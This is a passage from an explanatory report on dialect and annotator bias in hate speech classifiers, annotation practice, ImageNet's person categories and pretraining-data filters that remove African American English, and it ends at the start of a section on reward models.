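Blodgett and colleagues' model also relies on vocabulary. If it treats a swear word as a sign of AAE and annotators treat the same word as a sign of abuse, the correlation between AAE and abuse labels will look stronger than it is.

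To test whether single words explained the correlations between AAE and labels such as "hateful", Sap and colleagues removed all tweets containing a given word, recalculated the correlations, and repeated this for every word in the vocabulary. Almost all the correlations held. The exception was the weak one between AAE and "hateful" in the mixed dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing the reclaimed n-word.

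They also ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey, so this test did not need the dialect model. The classifier trained on the keyword dataset gave tweets by African Americans an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, about 1.5 times the 13.5% for tweets by white people. With dialect estimates on a different set of tweets, the ratio was about 2.1. The dialect model cannot have created that whole gap, because a gap also appears when tweets are grouped by stated race. The gap by race is smaller partly because many African Americans do not tweet in AAE, or do so only sometimes, so the difference between the two ratios does not measure the dialect model's error.

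#### Disputed right answers

The most serious problem is that none of these studies had correct labels to compare with. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and said that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that the true rates of abuse might differ between their two groups of tweets.

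The text of some posts does not determine whether they are hate speech. Davidson and colleagues ask what a moderator should do when a white user addresses the reclaimed n-word to a Black user. The same sentence can be friendly or hostile depending on the speaker and their relationship to the recipient, but a filter given only the text has to treat both cases alike.

Researchers at the Annenberg School for Communication gave identical hate speech to seven current moderation systems, including ones from OpenAI, Mistral and Google, and found that some flagged posts that others did not. The study compared results by the group a post attacked, not by the writer's dialect, but it shows that moderation systems cannot supply an agreed standard for hate speech either.

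### Attempts to repair the classifiers

New labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to correct for the bias during training. Xia and colleagues tried to hide the dialect from the classifier, much as others had tried to hide gender in word embeddings. In their system, an encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to predict toxicity, and an adversary uses them to guess whether the tweet is in AAE. Training alternates between two steps:

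1. The adversary learns to recognise AAE from the numbers.
2. The encoder and classifier change so as to make this sum as small as possible: *α* × (toxicity loss) + (1 − *α*) × (loss for an adversary's answer that differs from 0.5).

An output of 0.5 means the adversary predicts the dialect no better than chance. Xia and colleagues set *α* to 0.05, which put most of the weight on hiding the dialect.

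With the mixed dataset, false alarms for abuse on AAE tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and accuracy fell by less than one point. With the keyword dataset, false alarms rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues thought the second result was weak evidence about the method, because so few AAE tweets in the test data lacked a toxic label. But when they tried the keyword dataset's classifier on 20,000 other AAE tweets, which they assumed were harmless, false alarms again rose, from 23.7% to 24.3%.

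The adversary's accuracy at recognising AAE fell by only about 2 to 10 points, so the numbers still contained much of the dialect information. Further training removed more of it but also sharply reduced accuracy on toxicity. This is expected when the labels are linked to dialect, since a classifier that ignores dialect will agree with them less often.

#### Filtering and relabelling

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared several fixes on the mixed dataset. One was to train the classifier together with a simple model that received only the dialect estimates. The simple model could account for the link between dialect and toxicity, making the main classifier less likely to learn it, and the researchers discarded the simple model after training. Another fix kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for a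 classifier to learn, on the theory that classifiers often learn shortcuts from easy examples, such as treating any tweet with a swear word as toxic.

The remaining repair changed the labels. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, rewrite toxic-labelled AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier classed the rewritten tweet as harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. They relabelled 954 of 8,260 tweets, or 12%.

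| Training data or method | False alarms on AAE tweets | Tweets flagged, white authors | Tweets flagged, African American authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.84% | 7.24% | 12.61% |
| Joint training with a dialect model | 16.07% | 7.50% | 12.55% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.71% | 6.36% | 11.67% |
| Changed labels | 12.69% | 6.93% | 10.60% |

The last two columns come from a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race. Training on the hardest tweets reduced false alarms on AAE but barely changed the racial gap, which fell from 5.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Changing the labels gave the best results on both measures and reduced the racial gap to 3.7 points. Changing just 12% of the toxic AAE labels helped more than the specialised training methods did, which is good evidence that the labels were a large part of the problem.

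Zhou and colleagues relabelled the data only as a demonstration and warned against doing so in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE in training and could itself produce toxic text. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84% of them. The classifier's overall score (F1) dropped slightly, from 92.3 to 91.6, but this doesn't show whether the classifier got worse, because the score measures agreement with the old, biased labels. Zhou and colleagues recommended recruiting AAE speakers or experts as annotators instead.

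### Do current moderation systems still do this?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 still find problems with AAE and with reclaimed slurs, but few measure false alarms by dialect. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) did so for toxic-bert, a free and widely used classifier. The classifier gave 10,000 AAE tweets an average toxicity score of 0.28 and 10,000 tweets in standard American English a score of 0.15. The comparison shares two weaknesses with earlier studies: the dialect labels came from Blodgett and colleagues' model, and no one checked which tweets were really toxic. The developers of toxic-bert now recommend a successor, which Ghimire did not test.

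In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to commercial systems from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Jigsaw. Two of the researchers then read 928 posts that the systems had flagged but the datasets labelled harmless. They attributed 1% to 7% of each system's false alarms to dialect and up to 10% to reclaimed words. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group, such as Muslims or gay people, accounted for 6% to 27%.

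The low figures for dialect are shares of all false alarms, so they depend on how many AAE posts the test datasets contained. They do not show that AAE speakers face few false alarms. The researchers also judged that 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms were hateful.

Many platforms are now replacing older classifiers with large language models that apply a written policy to each post. These models may have learned prejudices about dialect from their training text. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested three such "guard models" on HateCheck, a public set of short test sentences. The smallest, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, flagged 52% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. The test also included harmless English sentences chosen to resemble hate speech. Qwen3Guard 0.6B flagged 41% of these, and a larger model from the same family flagged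 26%. The third model, PolyGuard, flagged 61% but missed almost none of the hateful statements that contain no slurs.

Larger models were better at telling hateful English sentences from harmless ones, though still clearly worse than human annotators. The test did not cover AAE specifically, and the models' makers designed them to screen chatbot requests, not social media posts. Some of the researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds its own safety systems.

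*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) comes closest to the original question. It tested four moderation systems and four general language models, most of them from 2024, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. None of the eight reliably matched these judgements, and all did worst on slurs that Black communities have reclaimed.

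Part of the disagreement may be unavoidable. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the community, which a system cannot determine from the text of a post. Some systems also output only whether a post is unsafe, so Chance and Chang had to count every "unsafe" result as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. They then gave the models explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, a remedy that needs no new training data. The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

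## Does it matter who labels the data and how labels are combined?

Who labels the data matters most for posts that people disagree about, where a majority vote can remove a smaller group's view almost entirely. Annotators' beliefs predict some of their ratings quite well, but their race, sex or age predicts an individual's ratings poorly, although group averages can still differ. Some newer methods keep the disagreement in the data, but a filter must either hide a post or show it, so someone still has to decide whose judgement counts.

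### What annotators believe

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) examined who finds which posts offensive. They ran two studies on Mechanical Turk with participants from the United States. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE) and contained no swearing, and five contained swear words but no slurs. In the second, which was closer to how researchers build a real dataset, 173 people rated 571 posts. Each post got six ratings, two each from white conservatives, white liberals and Black annotators.

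Participants also answered questions about seven attitudes. The scale for racist beliefs, for example, asked whether discrimination against minorities was still a problem and whether minorities had become too demanding. In the first study, all seven attitudes, and political leaning, correlated with how racist people found the anti-Black posts:

| Annotator's attitude | Correlation with racism ratings of anti-Black posts |
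|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.574 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.528 |
| Support for free speech even when it offends | −0.467 |
| Altruism | 0.441 |
| Conservative politics | −0.441 |
| Empathy | 0.286 |
| Traditionalism | −0.237 |
| Belief in one correct English | −0.167 |

The first figure means that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings (0.574² ≈ 0.33). Part of this link is almost guaranteed, because one of the five posts played down anti-Black racism, which is much the same attitude the scale measures. But the second study, with 113 anti-Black posts, found the same pattern.

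An annotator's own race mattered less. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups' ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly.

The results for AAE were weaker and less consistent. In the first study, annotators with more racist beliefs rated AAE posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, which explains less than 1% of the variation. In the second, where posts could also contain swearing and slurs, conservatives rated AAE posts as both more offensive and more racist. Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to rate AAE more harshly than Black annotators, but found no difference in either study. Hiring more Black annotators may therefore not be enough to correct the labels on AAE posts. However, the researchers compared annotators by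 race, not by whether they spoke the dialect.

Sap and colleagues also compared the annotators' ratings with toxicity scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's moderation program. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). On AAE posts, Perspective's scores agreed more with the ratings of people who believed in one correct English. Sap and colleagues called this a pilot study. It involved 80 such comparisons, and about four would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone.

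### How a majority vote removes a minority's view

Suppose that a fifth of all annotators belong to a group that a post insults. Within the group, 80% find the post offensive, and among everyone else 10% do. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator calls it offensive is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

A panel of five gives the post the label "offensive" if at least three members do, which has a probability of

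10 × 0.24³ × 0.76² + 5 × 0.24⁴ × 0.76 + 0.24⁵ ≈ 0.09

A panel drawn only from the insulted group would nearly always decide the other way:

| Where the annotators come from | One annotator says "offensive" | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative pool (20% from the group) | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| Balanced pool (50% from the group) | 45% | 41% | 35% |
| Only the group | 80% | 94% | over 99% |

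Adding annotators, the usual remedy for unreliable labels, makes the outcome here worse for the group unless its members are a large enough majority of the pool. A representative pool does not help either, because the group would have to supply about 57% of the annotators before a randomly chosen one had an even chance of calling the post offensive.

Real annotator pools may contain even fewer of the people who understand a post best. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, note that people with relevant experience, such as annotators from the communities that gang-related tweets discuss, are rare on ordinary crowd-work sites and would be outvoted there. They add that majority labels can contradict each other. With panels of five, about one in eleven posts like the one above is labeled "offensive" because of who happened to be on the panel, and a model trained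 on these labels treats those exceptions as noise.

Training on every individual rating does not solve this if the model must still give a single answer. In the example, 76% of the ratings are "acceptable", so a model makes the fewest mistakes by always predicting "acceptable". Testing on majority labels can also hide disagreement among raters. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, cite an earlier result in which a classifier for toxic comments had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.95 on majority labels. The AUC fell to 0.73 when researchers also counted the ratings of people outside the majority.

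### How much do demographic groups differ?

The 70-percentage-point gap in the example is far larger than the usual difference between demographic groups. Researchers have built several datasets to measure such differences. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced one in which a large and varied pool of people judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe. One part of it has 990 conversations and 173 raters, balanced by gender and between the United States and India, according to *SimBench* (2025). Pei and Jurgens's POPQUORN (2023) has about nine ratings per item.

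Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, analysed DICES, POPQUORN and an international dataset called D3CODE. They found systematic differences between groups. Annotators in Japan, for instance, were generally less likely than others to call a text offensive. But no single characteristic, such as age or gender, accounted for more than 1.7% of the variation in ratings of the same item in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 6.2% in D3CODE. Two annotators agreed 63% to 71% of the time overall, and being from the same group raised this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

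Groups can differ noticeably even when group membership explains such a small percentage of the variation. If 45% of one group and 55% of an equally large second group find a post offensive, the variance between the groups is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the total variance is 0.25, so group membership accounts for 1% of the variation. Guessing a person's answer from their group would be right 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. Yet the group averages differ by ten points, which could decide a close vote. By the same arithmetic, 1.7% corresponds to a gap of 13 points and 6.2% to a gap of about 25.

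Orlikowski and colleagues argued against relying on demographics in a 2023 paper on the "ecological fallacy", the mistake of inferring a person's views from their group's average. In 2025 they showed that an annotator's own earlier ratings predict new ones far better than demographics do, according to *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026).

Wang and colleagues think the two sides partly disagree because they measure different things. They had large language models predict ratings, with and without a description of the annotator. When the models reasoned about how the description might affect the rating, their accuracy for individuals hardly changed (0.587 without it and 0.588 with it). But the correlation between the average predicted rating of an item and its real average rose from 0.434 to 0.543. Averaging makes the gain visible because

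expected squared error = error in the predicted average + *σ*²/*n*

Here *σ*² is the variation between people that no description explains, and *n* is the number of annotators. For a single person, the second term can outweigh any improvement in the first. DICES averages 81 ratings per item, which makes the second term 81 times smaller.

An annotator's demographics are a poor guide to how that person will label an item, but leaving a group out of the pool can still change the average label.

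#### Recalling one's own experience

An annotator's demographic category is also a poor guide to whether they draw on relevant experience while labelling. Munir and colleagues tested this with 104 annotators and 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. Before labelling, 60 of the annotators had a short conversation with a language model about their own connection to the topic. The model turned each conversation into a first-person account, which the annotator could reread while working. The other 44 labelled the posts without having this conversation first.

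The conversation raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale. It also made people disagree more, raising the entropy of their answers from 1.88 to 2.05 bits. Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 2.32 when the five answers are equally common. If annotators had simply guessed what the researchers wanted to hear, their answers should have become more alike, though some guessing is still possible.

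Half of the annotators had direct experience of the topic, such as having migrated, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from the other half's. Recruiting people by background therefore changed the labels less than asking them to think about it did. The researchers wrote the posts specifically to divide readers and expect smaller effects on ordinary data.

### Models that learn an annotator's habits

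If individuals differ more than groups do, a dataset made by only a few people may teach a model their personal habits. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found this in datasets whose annotators wrote both the examples and the answers. For one of these datasets, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 multiple-choice science questions, and one person wrote 24% of them.

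Telling a model which annotator wrote each question raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%, with smaller gains on the two other datasets. A model could also often recognise the most productive annotators from their text alone. On OpenBookQA, models tested on questions by annotators whose work was left out of training were 12 to 23 points less accurate than in a test on randomly chosen questions.

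A model might do worse on some annotators' questions because those questions are harder. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a productive annotator's questions into the training data. In two of the three datasets, accuracy on that person's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the earlier low accuracy came from a lack of training examples in that person's style, not from unusually hard questions. The third dataset, with over 400,000 examples from 380 people, showed little of this effect.

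Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training data and the test data. Annotators who only tick boxes leave fewer personal patterns in the data than annotators who write text, but testing on different annotators would still be useful for hate speech labels.

### One standard or many opinions?

Annotators can disagree because they hold different opinions or because nobody told them which standard to apply. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset creators should choose between two kinds of instruction. Descriptive instructions ask for annotators' own views, while prescriptive instructions ask them to apply a given standard whether or not they agree with it. A social media company enforcing its own rules needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how people see hate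 speech needs descriptive ones.

They tried both on 200 tweets from the keyword dataset, with three groups of 20 annotators. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| What annotators received | Average agreement | *κ* |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
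| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, because one of the two labels was much more common than the other. The observed 73.9% is only about 7 points higher. The third group's results show that asking people to apply criteria achieves little if the criteria are only a short definition. These annotators apparently relied on their own opinions instead. Many hate speech datasets have instructions between the two kinds, and Röttger and colleagues think the resulting labels neither record a range of opinions properly nor reflect any one standard consistently.

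Detailed guidelines have the advantage that outsiders can read and challenge them, but they do not make a standard fair. If a rule treats reclaimed slurs as hate speech, twenty annotators who follow it carefully will agree and mislabel the same posts. Guidelines also have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement. A version of Facebook's guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021 was 300 pages long.

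Descriptive labels that represent a population are expensive to collect because each post needs labels from dozens or even hundreds of people. This is why the study with 641 annotators covered only 15 posts.

Working conditions can also produce high agreement. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025. It describes workers who give the answer they think the client wants instead of their honest opinion, because they may otherwise lose pay. It also criticises the common practice of treating disagreement as noise to remove.

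### Who wrote the list of labels?

Annotators usually choose from a list that someone else wrote, and that list can matter a lot. The categories in the image collection ImageNet, for example, came from WordNet, a dictionary database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling in 1985. The full ImageNet had 2,832 categories of people.

Some of ImageNet's labels for people were harmless, such as "scuba diver", but many were insults or judgements of character. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen describe a child in sunglasses labelled a "failure, loser" and a woman asleep on a plane labelled a "snob". They also trained a program, ImageNet Roulette, on the "person" categories and let the public upload photographs to see how it would label the people in them.

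More careful or more diverse annotators could not have fixed these labels. Mechanical Turk workers saw a category, its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on the pictures that matched. They could reject a picture for the category "snob", but they had no way in the task to object that nobody can recognise a snob from a photograph.

Requiring workers to agree introduced its own bias in ImageNet, which accepted a picture only if enough workers said it matched the category. In the category "Bahamian", this left mostly people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Fairer Datasets* that search engines had returned the most distinctive pictures, and workers could agree only on those. Requiring consensus may therefore produce an unrepresentative sample as well as questionable labels.

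Yang and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create ImageNet, began their review in September 2018, before the public could try ImageNet Roulette. Twelve graduate students from four countries judged 1,593 of the categories unsafe. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), 438 of these are offensive in any context and 1,155 can be offensive in some, such as labels for religion or sexual orientation. The unsafe categories contained 600,040 images, just over half of all the pictures of people. The researchers considered only 158 of the remaining 1,239 categories visual enough for an image collection.

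ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 of its categories of people, leaving 130. The removal did not affect the 1,000-category subset that most researchers use, which includes only three categories of people. The new list also depends on judgement, initially that of twelve students. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and planned to let the public report further categories.

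### Ways to keep the disagreement

The simplest alternative to a single label is to publish every annotator's rating, with an anonymous ID for each person. Users of the data can then combine the ratings differently or see which annotators disagreed. Sap and colleagues suggest that dataset creators also report annotators' attitudes, which a few short questions can measure.

#### One output per annotator

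Davani and colleagues built a model that predicts each annotator's rating separately. It learns a shared representation of the text from everyone's ratings and has a small final layer for each annotator. If the application needs a single label, it can be chosen by majority vote among the predictions.

They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three ratings per post. The usual method, which trains on majority labels, had an F1 score of 57.32 for predicting the majority label. The new model scored 59.49 and took only about two minutes longer to train. Eighteen separate models, one per annotator, scored only 53.54, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

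The new model raised fewer false alarms, which had often involved slurs or the names of social groups, but it found only 60% of the hateful posts, compared with 69% for the usual method. It classified one post praising Nazis as harmless because only 44% of its outputs labeled the post hateful, although all the annotators had.

With ratings from 82 people, the model did better than the usual method on two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 people who had given more than 1,000 ratings, it did better on four, but most of the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

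The clearer benefit is that the model's uncertainty can be used to flag posts people are likely to disagree about. This uncertainty is the share of "yes" predictions multiplied by the share of "no" predictions, so it ranges from 0 to 0.25. On the Gab posts, it averaged 0.049 when the model was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. A site could send the uncertain posts to a human moderator.

Modeling a separate output for each annotator takes a lot of computation when there are hundreds of them. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a method that groups annotators by how often they agree, without relying on demographics, and models each group. The method did better than both majority labels and individual outputs, and it needs fewer models.

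#### Choosing a jury

A majority vote among the model's outputs can still outvote a minority. Gordon and colleagues therefore let the developer choose whose predicted ratings count. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly between four ethnic groups.
2. The program draws annotators from the dataset who fit this description.
3. A model predicts how each of them would rate the new post, and the program averages the predictions.
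4. The program repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and takes the median result.

The model predicts the ratings of individuals rather than groups, so it can use each person's past ratings, which Orlikowski and colleagues found more informative than demographics. Its average error in predicting one person's rating was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same answer. It also predicted the combined label better (0.27 against 0.41). The program can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision, and a developer can vary the jury according to the subject of the post.

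Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries for a toxic-comment filter. The share of non-white members on their juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. These juries changed the decision on 14% of comments. This is some of the best evidence that the choice of annotators matters in practice, although most decisions stayed the same.

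Jury learning shows whose judgments a model follows, but the developer still chooses the jurors, and Gordon and colleagues assume that the developer means well. The method also depends on who labeled the original dataset. If only three of those annotators are non-binary, the same three people will fill every seat the developer gives to non-binary jurors.

### Opinion or mistake?

All these methods risk preserving errors, because some disagreement comes from tired, careless or confused annotators. Röttger and colleagues consider this a basic difficulty with descriptive labels. If no answer counts as correct, low agreement may reflect differing opinions or poor work, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

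One way to separate carelessness from real disagreement is to ask the same annotator again. Someone who gives the opposite answer the second time probably had no firm opinion. Gordon and colleagues cite a study which found that, even after accounting for this noise, more than a third of annotators on average disagreed with a "toxic" label. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement about toxicity.

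Statistical methods that look for unreliable annotators can mistake disagreement for error. A classic method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rate together. In the earlier example, 80% of the insulted group disagree with the usual label. If the data contain many such posts, the method may classify these annotators as unreliable and give their ratings less weight. *The Consensus Trap* criticises such methods for treating people as faulty sensors.

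A vote between perspectives makes little sense for other tasks, such as checking whether a vaccine contains a microchip, because the answer does not depend on who labels the data. Even so, three professional fact-checkers agreed unanimously on only half of the web pages in one study that Gordon and colleagues cite. More evidence or better-trained annotators would help resolve such disagreements.

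Even consistent, sincere disagreement may not be worth teaching to a model. People with strongly racist beliefs were a minority among the 641 annotators, so majority voting would usually discard their ratings too. A model with an output for each annotator would learn them. A developer who leaves these annotators off a jury has to argue that their view of anti-Black posts is wrong, since their ratings can't be dismissed as careless.

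## Whose writing and whose ratings shape large language models?

Large language models learn first from web text that resembles news, books and Wikipedia. Developers discard most of the web pages they collect, and their filters remove some dialects and subjects more often than others. The models then learn from raters' judgements of their answers, and training usually merges these judgements into a single standard. AI companies publish very little about the raters, who are now often models themselves.

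### How a filter scores a web page

Most of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages full of advertisements, computer code and repeated legal notices. OpenAI cut 45 terabytes of compressed pages to 570 gigabytes for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, by removing duplicates and applying a quality filter.

The filter is a classifier trained on two piles of text. One contains books, Wikipedia articles and pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the other contains random pages from Common Crawl. The classifier learns a weight *w* for each word or short phrase and scores a new page by how often each one occurs (*x*):

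*s* = σ(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Each text's label is the collection it came from, and no annotator reads the pages, so the score measures resemblance to the chosen sources. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gives a rule under which a page with score *s* is kept with probability 1/(2 − *s*)⁹, which is 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.3% for 0.1.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They then compared each school's average score with figures for its area. Holding the other factors constant, they found these differences:

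| Difference between schools | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely urban instead of entirely rural | +6.9 points |
| 10 points more adults with a college degree | +0.6 points |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 point |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 points |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 points |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. For example, an urban school might be in a county where 60% of adults have degrees, and a rural school in one where 20% do. If the urban school also has four times as many students and homes nearby cost four times as much, its expected score is 12.5 points higher. GPT-3's rule is almost twice as likely to keep an article that scores 0.30 as one that scores 0.175.

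However, these factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and the sample covers only schools that used one website template. Subject matter has larger effects. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

A high score from the filter does not mean that a text is good by other measures. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores of articles from reliable and unreliable news sites. For essays from an English language exam, the examiners' marks correlated only weakly (0.12) with the filter's scores, and the essay question predicted those scores far better. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than fan fiction.

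*AboutMe* (2024) compared ten filters on websites whose creators had described themselves on an "about" page. If a filter affected all groups equally, removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages would remove about a tenth of each group's pages. The GPT-3-style filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages, and one trained on Wikipedia alone removed 20% of the pages of people who called themselves "momma". Regional differences were smaller. Simple rules written for DeepMind's model Gopher, covering features such as length and repetition, removed 31% of pages from East Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. Pages by individuals survived more often than pages by organisations, so the filters did not consistently favour professional prose.

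### What a list of banned words removed

Some developers also delete every page that contains a word from a blocklist. Google did this for C4, a collection of 365 million web pages that it used to train its T5 models. The list had originally kept rude words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist. They sorted the pages by dialect, using the model that Blodgett and colleagues had trained on tweets:

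| Most likely dialect of the page | Removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English (AAE) | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The list also removed many pages that were not obscene. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual, while other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

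The text that remains in a collection can also carry prejudice. Dodge and colleagues asked a model built on T5 to choose between members of two ethnic groups in 294,000 questions, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model's answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and among the least favourable for "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The model's answers match this pattern, but the researchers did not retrain the model on different text, so they could not show that the text caused the answers.

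### African American English in newer collections

AAE was rare in C4 even before the blocklist. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched twelve large collections of training text and found AAE in 0.0009% to 0.18% of documents. In C4, the share was 0.11% without the blocklist and 0.07% with it. Dropping the blocklist would restore many pages, but AAE would still be very scarce, partly because people mostly speak it and seldom use it on ordinary websites.

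Even these shares are probably too high. Three native speakers of AAE checked a sample of the C4 documents the dialect model had picked out. They found features of AAE in 45% of the documents with the lowest qualifying probabilities and in only 23% of those with the highest. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

The texts that did contain AAE features often gave a distorted picture of the dialect. The speakers judged that 51% of those from C4 were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. At least 12% of the documents that the dialect model selected from C4 overlapped with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on such text may associate AAE with song lyrics and marketing more than with everyday conversation. The speakers also rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing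 stereotypes, but they agreed little on which ones.

Deas and colleagues then tested sixteen automatic filters, and thirteen were more likely to remove AAE than white-aligned English. This result is less certain than it looks because the test counted texts as AAE if the dialect model gave them a probability of at least 0.8, and the native speakers had confirmed fewer than a third of the C4 documents in that range. The filters may partly have been removing lists of names. In a second test with known sources, eleven of the sixteen were more likely to keep transcripts of AAE conversations than song lyrics or tweets. Few such transcripts are online, so the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

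### Filters and languages in current models

Many newer filters judge quality by another language model's ratings. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes how this worked for FineWeb-Edu, a public collection: Meta's Llama 3 70B rated a sample of pages for educational value, and a smaller model learned to copy its ratings. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on school and university exam questions, but the collection had the smallest share of AAE that Deas and colleagues found, 0.0009%. Developers often choose filters by such exam scores. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the makers of DCLM, another public collection, chose their classifier this way. Exams contain almost no AAE, so a developer who tunes a filter to exam scores will not notice that it removes AAE.

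The largest companies do not publish enough to show whether their filters have similar effects. European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, "filtered for quality and safety", with "strong English coverage". It does not give any language's share of the text or explain how the quality filter works. Anthropic (2026) also gives no shares for Claude Opus 5. It lists English, Chinese, French and Spanish among the widely spoken languages in the training data, and Basque, Breton and Korean among the languages with lower volumes of data.

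The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found 80 such summaries but could not find one for another 46 models that it thought needed one. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. These grades are partly due to the official form. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the form protects trade secrets by requiring only a broad range for the amount of data and a description of the data's general characteristics. A company could fill it in correctly without revealing anything about dialects.

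Greater openness is possible. Apertus, a model from the publicly funded Swiss AI Initiative, gets grades of A and A+. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers document every processing step and have released the code that recreates the training data, which covers 1,811 languages. Outsiders can therefore check whose writing the filters removed.

### How choices between answers become a score

A model trained only on web text can continue a document but often answers questions badly. Developers therefore show raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better. These choices are called preference data. To learn from them, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each answer a reward *r* and assumes that

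probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

If A's reward is 2 points higher, raters should choose it 88% of the time. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict *r* from the text of the request and the answer. Training adjusts it to make this loss small over all comparisons:

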